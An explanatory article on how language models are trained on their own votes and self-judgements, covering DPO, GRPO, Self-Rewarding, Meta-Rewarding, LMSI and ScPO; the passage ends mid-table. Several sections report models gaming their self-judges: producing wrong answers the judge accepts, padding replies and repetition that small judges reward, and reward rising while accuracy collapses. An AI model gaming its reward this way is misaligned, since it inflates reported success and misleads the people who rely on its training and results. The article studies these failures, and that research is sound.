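# How language models train on their own judgements and votes, and what semantic voting changes

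## How a model can supply its own training signal

Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, where they learn to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Later training shapes how they respond, and it needs a signal of which responses are better. This signal usually comes from outside the model, such as when a person compares two responses or a program checks the answer to a maths problem against a known solution. A model can also supply the signal itself, either by grading its own responses or by answering the same question many times so that the training procedure can take the most common answer as correct. Researchers call a model's own answer or score a *pseudo-label* when training treats it as the truth.

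Interest in pseudo-labels comes mostly from the price of real ones. A computer can check a million attempts at a maths problem once somebody has written down the answer, but somebody has to write it down, and then do the same for the next problem. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, make this point about automatic scoring in general: every new task still needs its own answer, test or preference, and in expert fields these are expensive. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, add that as models reach or pass human experts in a specialised field, reliable labels become hard to get at all. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: the model tries out responses, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.)

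A pseudo-label contains only information already in the model's own output, whereas a label from outside may add information the model lacks. Training on pseudo-labels can therefore help only if some pattern in that output correlates with correctness. For voting, the hope is that correct answers recur more often than any particular wrong answer.

### Sampling, extraction and the vote

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Each sampled response is called a *rollout*. On a maths problem, a rollout typically contains several lines of reasoning and then a final answer. A small program called an extractor pulls out the answer, for instance by looking for the number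 after "The answer is". Normalisation then removes superficial differences such as stray spaces. Under *exact matching*, two answers count as the same only if they are identical after extraction and normalisation.

Voting over rollouts began as a way to pick an output. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled many reasoning paths for each question, threw the reasoning away, and returned the answer that occurred most often:

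$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer extracted from rollout $i$, $m$ is the number of rollouts, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Voting over 40 rollouts per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. The share of rollouts that agreed with the winning answer also correlated closely with accuracy, so low agreement could be used to flag answers that were more likely to be wrong.

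The gain in those experiments depended on the model. UL2-20B, a much weaker one, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3% on the same problems. Weighting each vote by the probability PaLM assigned to the whole solution, adjusted for length, made almost no difference (74.1%, against 74.4% for a simple count), because PaLM gave right and wrong solutions nearly equal probabilities.

Voting did not train the model. Wang and colleagues suggested using the winning answers as fine-tuning data, but left that to future work. They also noted that the main restriction on voting is that the final answer has to come from a fixed set. Open-ended text would need a good measure of consistency between responses, such as whether two of them agree or contradict each other.

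*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *test-time scaling*, which uses more computation on a question and typically leaves no lasting change in the model, from *test-time learning*, which alters the model's state. Using the vote as a training target moves a method from scaling to learning. A wrong vote then does more than make one answer wrong, because it alters parameters that the model uses for every later question. If the procedure runs in rounds, the altered model also produces the next round of votes.

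### How a signal changes the model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for human preferences, trains on pairs. Each pair consists of a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$ to the same prompt $x$. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

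The term $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ is the probability under a frozen reference copy, normally the model before training. The first logarithm measures how far training has raised the probability of the preferred response, and the second does the same for the dispreferred one. Their difference is the margin. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the margin, scaled by $\beta$, into a number between 0 and 1, and the negative logarithm makes the loss fall as the margin grows. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. The constant $\beta$ comes from the objective behind DPO, where a larger value keeps the model closer to the reference.

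At the first step the two copies are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other, the loss drops to about 0.626 with $\beta = 0.1$. Each update raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, and it gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. This weighting is sensible when the labels are trustworthy, but it can give extra weight to wrong pseudo-labels, because a wrong label can make a pair look badly ranked.

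Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) needs no pairs. It is a form of reinforcement learning from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a mathematical model. Older methods such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) train a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of a group of rollouts to the same prompt. If rollout $i$ has reward $r_i$ in a group of $G$, its *advantage* is

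$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes every token of the rollout more probable, and a negative one makes every token less probable. Two safeguards limit the change: a clip on how far the probability ratio can carry a single update, and a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The formula works with any reward, whether it comes from an answer key, a trained scorer or the model itself.

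### Ten rollouts to one problem

One of the test questions in the self-consistency experiments runs as follows. Henry made two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. How far did he travel between the stops? The answer is 60 − 20 − 15 = 25 miles. PaLM's greedy answer was 40, because it subtracted the first 20 miles and forgot the last 15. Suppose that a model produces these ten rollouts (the answers are invented for illustration):

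| Rollout | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted answer | 25 | 40 | 25 | 25 | 45 | 25 | 40 | 25 | 25 | 40 |
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| GRPO advantage | +0.82 | −1.22 | +0.82 | +0.82 | −1.22 | +0.82 | −1.22 | +0.82 | +0.82 | −1.22 |

The answer 25 has six votes, 40 has three and 45 has one, so 25 becomes the pseudo-label. Each rollout that ends in 25 gets reward 1 and the others get 0. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, which gives the advantages in the last row. For DPO, rollout 1 could be the preferred response and rollout 2 the dispreferred one. The loss uses the full text of both, including the reasoning. Any of the six rollouts that end in 25 can be paired with any of the other four, which gives 24 possible pairs. Neither method checks the reasoning, so a rollout that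 reached 25 through two errors that cancelled out would get the same reward as a sound one.

The exact advantages depend on conventions. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on the GRPO update, notes that the formula for the standard deviation affects the estimate. Dividing by nine instead of ten in that formula, as statisticians do for samples, would give advantages of +0.77 and −1.16. Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation at all, which leaves +0.4 and −0.6. If all ten rollouts agreed, every reward would equal the mean, and a small constant in the denominator would prevent division by zero. Every advantage would then be zero, so the model would learn nothing from the group under GRPO, even if the shared answer were wrong.

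Voting also needs rules for ties and missing answers. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) breaks ties in favour of the answer sampled first and leaves rollouts with no extractable answer out of every group.

If the counts were swapped, so that 40 had six votes and 25 had three, the same calculation would give each correct rollout −1.22 and each rollout ending in 40 +0.82. The mistake could not be detected from these rewards alone. With the true answer as the label, the correct rollouts would have received +1.53 and all the others −0.65.

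More rollouts make the vote more accurate only when the model's usual answer is right. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons for a wrong vote. The sample may misrepresent what the model usually answers, or the model's usual answer may itself be wrong. When there are two possible answers and the model's probability of giving the right one differs from 1/2 by at least $\gamma$, the chance that a vote of $m$ rollouts misses the model's usual answer is at most $e^{-2m\gamma^2}$. With 201 rollouts, the chance of a wrong vote is therefore below 2% for a model that is right 60% of the time, but above 98% for one that is right 40% of the time.

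Each update combines many prompts, so the damage from a wrong pseudo-label also depends on the rest of the batch. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared the updates from majority votes with those from true answers on five models. At practical batch sizes, a prompt's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 prompts had a wrong majority, and the combined update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them. Errors that differ from prompt to prompt mostly cancel, but errors that share a direction do not, however large the batch. These results are weaker evidence about a whole training run than about a single update, and the run with true answers finished with higher held-out majority accuracy.

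### Four sources of signal

In *self-judging*, a prompt asks the model to score or compare its own responses, and the scores are then used to select training pairs or as rewards. This is the most flexible source of training signal because it works for any kind of text. However, it takes extra computation, and Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Voting*, warn that the model may favour its own output and that small models may judge poorly.

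*Majority voting* on exact answers is the method used in the Henry example. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a reward for training on unlabelled test questions, and the reward function is only a few lines long. Majority voting needs no judge, but it does need an extractor and a rule for deciding when two answers match.

Voting by meaning still rewards agreement but loosens the rule for what counts as a match. One version groups responses that mean the same thing and rewards those in large groups. Another, *semantic voting*, uses a small separate model to measure how similar in meaning each response is to the others, and scores the response by its average similarity.

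The last source is the model's confidence in its own tokens. A *certainty-based reward* can be the average log-probability of the tokens in a rollout, or a measure of how sharply the model's probabilities concentrate on a few candidates at each step. It needs only one rollout and does not require answers to match. But Yang and colleagues note that confidence must correlate with correctness on the task. PaLM assigned nearly equal probabilities to right and wrong solutions, so this correlation cannot be assumed.

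### Where exact matching breaks down

Matching equivalent answers is difficult even in mathematics. Suppose that two of Henry's six correct rollouts had ended in "25", two in "25 miles" and two in "twenty-five". A strict comparison would count three answers with two votes each, and 40 would win with three. Good normalisation fixes this case, but the general problem is hard to solve. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic answer checkers, reports an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct, most often rejected because of language, formatting or notation. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that, on a dataset with more varied answers, three rule-based checkers accepted only 35%, 47% and 58% of the correct ones, while almost never accepting a wrong one. Those checkers compared responses with a reference answer, but the same strictness in a vote would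 split the votes for one answer among the different ways of writing it.

An *open-ended task* has many acceptable responses and no single answer to check against. Translation is the standard example. The German sentence "Es regnet in Strömen" can become "It's pouring", "It is raining heavily" or "The rain is coming down in torrents". For a whole paragraph, ten rollouts will probably give ten different texts, each with one vote. If the tie goes to the first, it gets reward 1 and the other nine get 0, so the GRPO advantages are +3 and −0.33 respectively. Training would strongly reinforce one translation only because it came first, and discourage nine others that may be just as good.

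Whether a model's answers can be put to a vote depends more on the form of the question than on its subject, as medical questions show. The answer to a multiple-choice question such as "Which of these four drugs is the usual first treatment?" is a letter, so the votes for each letter can be counted. A patient who asks what to do about a cough that has lasted three weeks needs a response that covers likely causes, things to try at home, and signs that call for a doctor. Two good responses may order these differently or choose different examples. Such responses have no final line to extract, and exact matching would count two doctors as disagreeing even if they agreed on everything that matters.

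## A model that grades its own answers: Self-Rewarding Language Models

Self-judging doesn't need responses to match, so it can handle tasks where an exact vote fails, such as medical advice. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the training loop that much of the later research builds on. The researchers had one model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, write responses, grade them and then train on the grades. Training on human preferences often uses a separate reward model, which learns to predict what people prefer and then stays frozen while the language model trains. The researchers reasoned that if one model did both jobs, its grading could improve along with its answers.

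### How much human labelling the loop needs

The loop still starts from human data, which Yuan and colleagues took from Open Assistant, a public dataset of conversations that people wrote and ranked. They fine-tuned the base model on 3,200 instructions, each with a top-ranked human response, and on 1,630 examples of grading. A model fine-tuned only on the first set generated the grades, each with a short justification and a score, and the researchers kept those whose scores ranked the responses in the same order as people had.

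Without the grading examples, the model tended to score answers 4 out of 5, and the first round of self-grading produced 541 usable training pairs instead of 3,964.

These counts omit some outside help, as only the rewards came entirely from the model itself. A different model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had trained on more than a million human annotations, wrote the new prompts for the loop. The researchers also decided when to stop training by having Anthropic's Claude 2 compare successive versions of the model.

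### From grades to preference pairs

The grading prompt awards up to five points, one at a time. A response gets the first point for being relevant, the second for covering a substantial part of the question, and the third for answering its basic elements in a useful way. The fourth is for a clear and well-organised answer written from an AI assistant's perspective, and the fifth is for an expert answer that fits the question perfectly and contains nothing superfluous. The model writes a justification of up to 100 words and then the total. Its agreement with human rankings of pairs was 65.1% with this prompt, compared with 26.6% when the same model used an earlier prompt that asked it to choose one of five described levels of quality.

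For each new instruction, the model samples four responses and grades each of them three times. If the average grades are 3.33, 4.00, 4.33 and 3.67, the third response becomes the preferred one, the first becomes the dispreferred one, and the other two go unused. If all four average 4.00, the instruction produces no pair. DPO then trains the model on the pairs. The dispreferred responses were essential. When Yuan and colleagues instead fine-tuned on 11,254 responses graded 5 out of 5, the model did no better than their baseline.

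Yuan and colleagues describe three iterations, two of which use DPO. Supervised fine-tuning on the human seed data produces the first model, $M_1$. DPO on 3,964 pairs that $M_1$ generates and grades produces $M_2$, and DPO on 6,942 pairs from $M_2$ produces $M_3$.

### Results on Llama 2 70B

The best-known test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

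| | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings of pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average response length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The win rate doubled, and the model's judging also improved, though mostly before it had graded anything for training. The examples based on human rankings raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two rounds of self-rewarding added another 3 points.

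Some of the gain in win rate may come from length alone, because responses became 2.3 times as long and models that act as judges tend to favour longer text. Yuan and colleagues also compared responses to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model had written each one, and their preferences agreed with GPT-4's. This makes it less likely that the gain reflects only GPT-4's preferences, but people may also prefer longer answers.

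Accuracy on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K fell slightly, and the win rate on mathematical and logical instructions did not improve. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their method mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has.

### Why the gains level off

Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to saturate, but they stopped after three iterations. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports four iterations of self-rewarding with a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After fine-tuning on the grading examples, this model had a length-corrected win rate of 25.5% on AlpacaEval 2. The four iterations raised it to 26.9%, 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5%, so the last one added only 0.6 percentage points.

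One explanation is that the loop trains the model to write better responses but never directly trains it to grade them better. As the responses improve, their scores also cluster near the top of the five-point scale and no longer distinguish better responses from worse ones.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, point to the training pairs instead. The preferred and the dispreferred response both come from the current model, so they improve together and become more alike. The gradient of the DPO loss, which sets the direction and size of each update, is

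$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\bigl(1-\sigma(\hat r)\bigr)\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\bigr]$$

where $\hat r$ is the margin after scaling by $\beta$. If the two responses have nearly the same internal representation in the model, the two terms in the square brackets nearly cancel, and the model learns almost nothing from the pair. In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, the quality gap between the two responses, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold over four iterations.

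Their remedy preserves the contrast between the two responses. It takes the dispreferred response from the initial model whenever that model's worst response scores lower than the current model's worst. It can take the preferred response from a temporary model trained for one more round. With similar computation, this gave a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding. The remedy adds no training for the judge, so a lack of contrast within the pairs probably accounts for much of the plateau by itself.

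### Training the judge as well

Meta-Rewarding has the same model write responses, grade them and judge its own judgements. In each round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes seven responses to each of 5,000 prompts and grades every response 11 times. For each prompt, it takes the response whose grades vary most, compares its judgements of that response in pairs, and decides which judgement in each pair applies the grading rules more accurately. An Elo calculation, the method used to rank chess players, turns these comparisons into a ranking. The best and worst judgements form a DPO pair that trains the model's grading, and pairs of responses train its writing.

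The method also tries to keep responses from getting longer. It picks the shortest response with a grade close to the highest as the preferred one, and the longest response with a grade close to the lowest as the dispreferred one.

| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| After fine-tuning on grading examples | 25.5% | 24.2% |
| After four rounds of self-rewarding with length control | 35.5% | 27.3% |
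| After four rounds of Meta-Rewarding | 39.4% | 29.1% |

The model's score rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 20.6% to 29.1% on Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult questions. Judging the judgements accounts for only part of these gains. It adds about 4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.8 on Arena-Hard over self-rewarding with the same length control, and each Arena-Hard score has a margin of error of about 2 points. The examples based on human rankings had already contributed 3.6 of the 8.5 points gained on Arena-Hard before self-rewarding began.

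It is also unclear how much the judge improved. GPT-4 had a consistent preference on 170 pairs, and the final model agreed with that preference 57.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% for self-rewarding alone and 50% for guessing. When each model picked the best and worst of its own responses, GPT-4 agreed with 64.5% of the choices under Meta-Rewarding and 64.4% under self-rewarding.

Meanwhile, the model's judgements of its own judgements became more biased. When two judgements gave different grades, the model chose the one with the higher grade 63% of the time at first and 98% one iteration later. The average grade rose from 4.1 to over 4.7. The model's bias towards whichever judgement came first also grew, from 44% to 68% on the researchers' measure, even though they had presented every pair in both orders to counteract it. They trained the judge only in the first two of the four rounds.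 *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026), a survey of such methods, lists biases that the models share as an unsolved problem.

### Preferences that distort the grades

A model that gives its own responses high grades may be biased, or its responses may simply be good. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that comparing a judge's scores for its own outputs with its scores for other models' outputs can wrongly suggest bias when the other models are worse. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores for its own responses with separate reference judgements of the same responses. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank outside judges give it.

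The bias remains under some of these controls. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether judges favour their own text only because it is more predictable to them. Its ratio exceeds 1 when a judge scores itself more generously. Among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was 1.48 for programming problems but only 1.03 for health questions. For programs that the judge recognised as its own, it was 1.88.

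In a self-rewarding loop, all the candidates come from the same model, so this bias can affect training only if some responses get a larger bonus than others. An equal bonus would leave their order unchanged. The higher ratio for programs that the judge recognised suggests that the bonus is unequal, in which case the loop would favour the model's most typical style.

Candidate responses differ in length, so a preference for length directly changes the training pairs. In the Meta-Rewarding experiments, when the researchers turned off length control in the fourth round of self-rewarding, the ordinary win rate rose from 34.6% to 36.1%, but the length-controlled rate slipped from 34.9% to 34.7%. The extra text raised the ordinary win rate without improving the responses by the measure that corrects for length.

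Small judges are especially easy to exploit. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a judge with 3 billion parameters rewarded very long replies, needless questions and word-for-word repetition of earlier turns. A reward based on length stopped some of this but led to other tricks. All these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that the researchers did not use in training because of its cost.

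### Convincing wrong answers

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer GSM8K maths questions, judge whether its answers were correct, and train with DPO to prefer the ones it had accepted. After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

Accuracy was so low because the model had to answer with almost no reasoning. Zhou did this deliberately, to leave room for errors. If $a$ is the accuracy, $F$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $M$ the share of correct answers that it rejects, then the gap between the acceptance rate and the accuracy is

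$$(1-a)F - aM \;\le\; 1-a$$

A model that is usually right therefore has little room to overestimate its own accuracy. With an initial accuracy of 21%, the limit was 0.79 and the gap reached 0.74. When the same model could reason at length, its accuracy was 84%, the limit was 0.16 and the gap was 0.09. The risk is greatest on tasks the model mostly gets wrong, where a new training signal would also be most valuable.

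Other judges did not solve the problem. A panel of three models from different families, which accepted an answer only if all three did, accepted 55% of the wrong ones. With Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge, the effect appeared in only three of five runs. A control run that used the true answers as the reward improved accuracy by only 3 points, so the experiment is better evidence of inflated rewards than of how much learning the model missed.

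Making the judge write down its own answer before assessing a proposed one did work. It then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when the instructions merely told it to recompute the answer. The model could solve 93% of these problems when it reasoned, but seeing a proposed answer had biased it towards accepting that answer. With this fix, the judge is like an additional voter, because it produces its own answer and checks whether the two match. The method therefore needs answers that a program can compare, and Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work.

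Accuracy can fall in longer training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewards a model when an evaluator gives the desired answer to questions such as whether the model's solution is correct. When the model was its own evaluator, its accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply while the reward kept growing, a pattern known as *collapse*. Its reasoning became formulaic and disconnected from the problem. Giving the evaluator the true answer for 1% of the prompts prevented this.

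### When checking is easier than answering

Self-judging is best justified on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one. In the number puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7, one way to reach 19 is (7 × 3) − 2. Finding this may require trying many combinations, but checking it takes one multiplication and one subtraction. Integration is similar, because differentiating a proposed solution is usually much easier than finding it. Researchers call this difference the *generation-verification gap*.

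*Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *RLSR*) used both tasks. Qwen 2.5 7B trained with GRPO, and a frozen copy of the same model marked each final answer as correct or incorrect. The copy did not receive the surrounding explanation, which could have misled it. On Countdown, the researchers tried four judging prompts. With the three less explicit prompts, the model learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. With the most explicit prompt, it improved by about 20%, as much as it did when a program checked the arithmetic.

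On simple integrals, the judge accepted about 10% of bad answers and rejected about 10% of good ones, yet the model kept improving. The researchers then trained it on 9,000 generated variants of problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a university competition. Its score reached 43%, an 8% improvement over the base model, before levelling off. They suspected that the frozen judge prevented further gains.

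He and colleagues repeated the Countdown test with two Qwen3 base models, at 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and 4,000 training problems. They tracked reward accuracy, the share of rollouts whose reward matched the one based on the true answer. It dipped near step 200, as training pushed the model toward exploiting its own judge, then recovered and stayed above 0.5. The true reward rose throughout, and self-verification clearly beat a certainty-based reward on held-out problems. These results are better evidence of learning than the reward accuracy, because an accuracy of 0.5 would still mean that half the rollouts got the wrong reward.

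He and colleagues group self-verification with compilers and proof checkers, which stay just as reliable when the model changes. The comparison holds for the arithmetic, but a language model still has to do that arithmetic. Their smaller base model succeeded with only one of two judging prompts. The version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both, and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

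Longer mathematical solutions are harder to check. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, applied ordinary self-rewarding to two Qwen2.5-Math models. Over three rounds of DPO, average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 51.9% to 53.1% for the 7B model and fell from 57.1% to 55.8% for the 72B model. The decline is weak evidence because two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems, so a few answers can move the average by more than a point.

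Having the model compare individual steps of a solution, instead of grading the whole, improved results from 51.3% to 55.7% and from 55.9% to 60.6%. A single step is easier to check than a full solution. However, this method needed considerable outside help at the start, including judgements from OpenAI's o1 model.

Programs can check answers to Countdown and integration problems, so the researchers could measure their judges' mistakes. Open-ended tasks generally have no such check. Judging a translation, for example, takes much the same knowledge of both languages as writing one. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), models that trained directly on their own assessments of stories began to insert stray non-English tokens into the text. SERL and SERPO are later attempts to rebuild self-judging for open-ended tasks.

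### A guarantee about confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical explanation of why repeated self-rewarding improves a model. Their version has no grading prompt. The reward for a response is its log-probability under the current model:

$$r_t(y|x) = \log \pi_t(y|x)$$

This is a certainty-based reward. The ideal update raises every response's probability to a power greater than 1 and rescales the results to add up to 1. With a power of 2, for example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The most probable response becomes even more probable, whether or not it is correct.

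Their main theorem concerns $y_T^*$, the model's own most probable response after $T$ rounds. It limits how often the model gives that response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less:

$$\Pr_x\bigl[\pi_T(y_T^*|x)\le 1-\delta\bigr] \;\lesssim\; \frac{A+B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}}$$

The numerator has a fixed part, $A = 1/\sqrt{c}$, and a part that depends on the number of rounds, $B_T = q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\kappa_0}$, where $q = 1/\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}$.

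Here $n$ is the number of samples per round, and $\kappa_0$ is the average of $1/\pi_0(y_0^*|x)$, which is large when the initial model gives its top response a low probability. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives to its top response on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up. The symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Because $q$ is less than 1, $B_T$ shrinks with every round, and Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds can overcome a poor initial model.

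The theorem doesn't depend on whether a response is correct. If a model's most probable response to the problem about Henry's bike trip ended in 40, the theorem would describe the model becoming more confident in 40.

The claim about poor starts also has a problem. The definition of $c$ includes the initial model, so $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$ and $B_T$ is at most $A$. The sum $A + B_T$ therefore falls by at most half, however many rounds there are. An unsure initial model keeps the bound large through its effect on $c$, even after the term with $\kappa_0$ has vanished.

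The bound is also too loose to be useful for long responses. If the most probable response has 200 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, its total probability is about $7\times10^{-10}$. The term $1/\sqrt{c}$ is then at least 37,000, and $n$ would have to exceed a billion for $\sqrt{n}$ to cancel it.

The guarantee does not carry over to the prompted judge of Yuan and colleagues. The proof assumes that the reward is the log-probability, but a prompted judge can give the higher grade to the less probable response. A judge adds information only when it ranks responses differently from their probabilities, and the theorem does not cover those cases. Fu and colleagues argue that the early gains and later plateaus in experiments match the exponential decay in their bound. But exponential decay would make the first gain the largest, and in the Meta-Rewarding experiments the four rounds of ordinary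 self-rewarding added 1.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 0.6 points.

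## Training on the majority answer: LMSI, ScPO and TTRL

Voting replaces the judge with a count, so a wrong answer can no longer win by sounding convincing, though it can still win if it is common. Between 2022 and 2025, researchers gradually made voting part of training. LMSI (Language Model Self-Improved) trains a model to imitate the solutions that reach the winning answer. ScPO (Self-Consistency Preference Optimization) trains it on pairs of solutions, one whose answer won the vote and one whose answer lost. TTRL turns the vote into a reward and repeats the vote throughout training.

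### LMSI: imitating the solutions that won

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), Huang, Gu and colleagues trained a model on its own majority answers, which the self-consistency experiments had left to future work. They used the same model as those experiments, PaLM-540B, and gave it the training questions from six benchmarks without the answers. One was GSM8K. The others test numerical reading comprehension (DROP), common sense (ARC and OpenBookQA) and whether one sentence follows from another (two parts of ANLI).

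The model wrote 32 solutions to each question, and the researchers kept every solution that ended in the most common answer. In the example of Henry's bike trip, they would have kept the six rollouts that ended in 25. They put each kept solution into four formats, two with the reasoning and two with only the answer, and fine-tuned the model for 10,000 steps.

This procedure gives a winning answer more weight in training when more solutions agree on it. A question contributes all 32 of its solutions if they agree, but only ten if the winning answer has ten votes. On GSM8K, wrong winning answers tended to have fewer votes than correct ones, so each typically made up less of the training data.

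The table gives accuracy in percent on questions that were not in the training data.

| | One answer, before | Vote, before | One answer, after | Vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5 | 74.4 | 73.5 | 82.1 |
| DROP | 70.6 | 78.2 | 76.2 | 83.0 |
| ARC | 85.2 | 88.7 | 88.3 | 89.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 86.4 | 90.0 | 93.0 | 94.4 |
| ANLI-A2 | 58.9 | 64.5 | 65.3 | 66.5 |
| ANLI-A3 | 60.6 | 63.4 | 67.3 | 67.9 |

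After training, a single answer was almost as accurate on GSM8K as the majority vote had been before training, and more accurate on OpenBookQA and both parts of ANLI. The vote also became more accurate. A model trained on all six sets of questions together also improved on six benchmarks it had not trained on, for example from 35.8% to 39.0% on AQUA, a set of arithmetic problems.

Much of the gain came from training on the reasoning as well as the answers. Training on answers alone brought single-answer accuracy on GSM8K to 61.6%, compared with 73.5% for the full method. Real questions also helped more than invented ones. When PaLM generated its own training questions from ten real ones, its accuracy reached 66.2%.

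Training also raised the best sampling temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, from 0.7 to 1.2. Huang and colleagues believe the model needed the extra randomness because training had made its output less varied.

### ScPO: pairs weighted by the vote

LMSI discards the solutions that lost the vote. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used them as dispreferred responses in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*. Their model wrote eight responses to each maths problem. A response with the most common answer became the preferred one, and a response with the least common answer the dispreferred one. In the first round, the researchers dropped problems where the most common answer had less than half of the votes. In the second, they raised this threshold to 70% on GSM8K and 60% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

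Each pair has a weight that depends on the margin of victory:

$$w(x) = \frac{V(y^+) - V(y^-)}{k}$$

Here $V$ counts the votes for a response's answer, $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and dispreferred responses, and $k$ is the number of responses. For Henry's trip, ScPO would pair one of the six responses ending in 25 with the only one ending in 45, and the weight would be (6 − 1)/10 = 0.5. The loss multiplies the DPO loss by this weight and adds a second term:

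$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ScPO}} = w(x)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha\, w(x)}{|y^+|}\log M_\theta(y^+|x)$$

$M_\theta$ is the model in training, $|y^+|$ is the length of the preferred response, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the second term. DPO depends only on the margin between the two responses, which can grow even while both become less probable. The second term directly pushes up the probability of the preferred response.

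The weight reduces the effect of close votes, which are wrong more often. It does not prevent training on a popular mistake, because a wrong answer with nine of ten votes would give its pair a weight of 0.8.

Prasad and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3 8B for two rounds and compared several training signals on GSM8K.

| | One answer | Vote of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.2% | 51.8% |
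| Pairs from an external reward model | 50.1% | 61.3% |
| LMSI | 56.7% | 62.6% |
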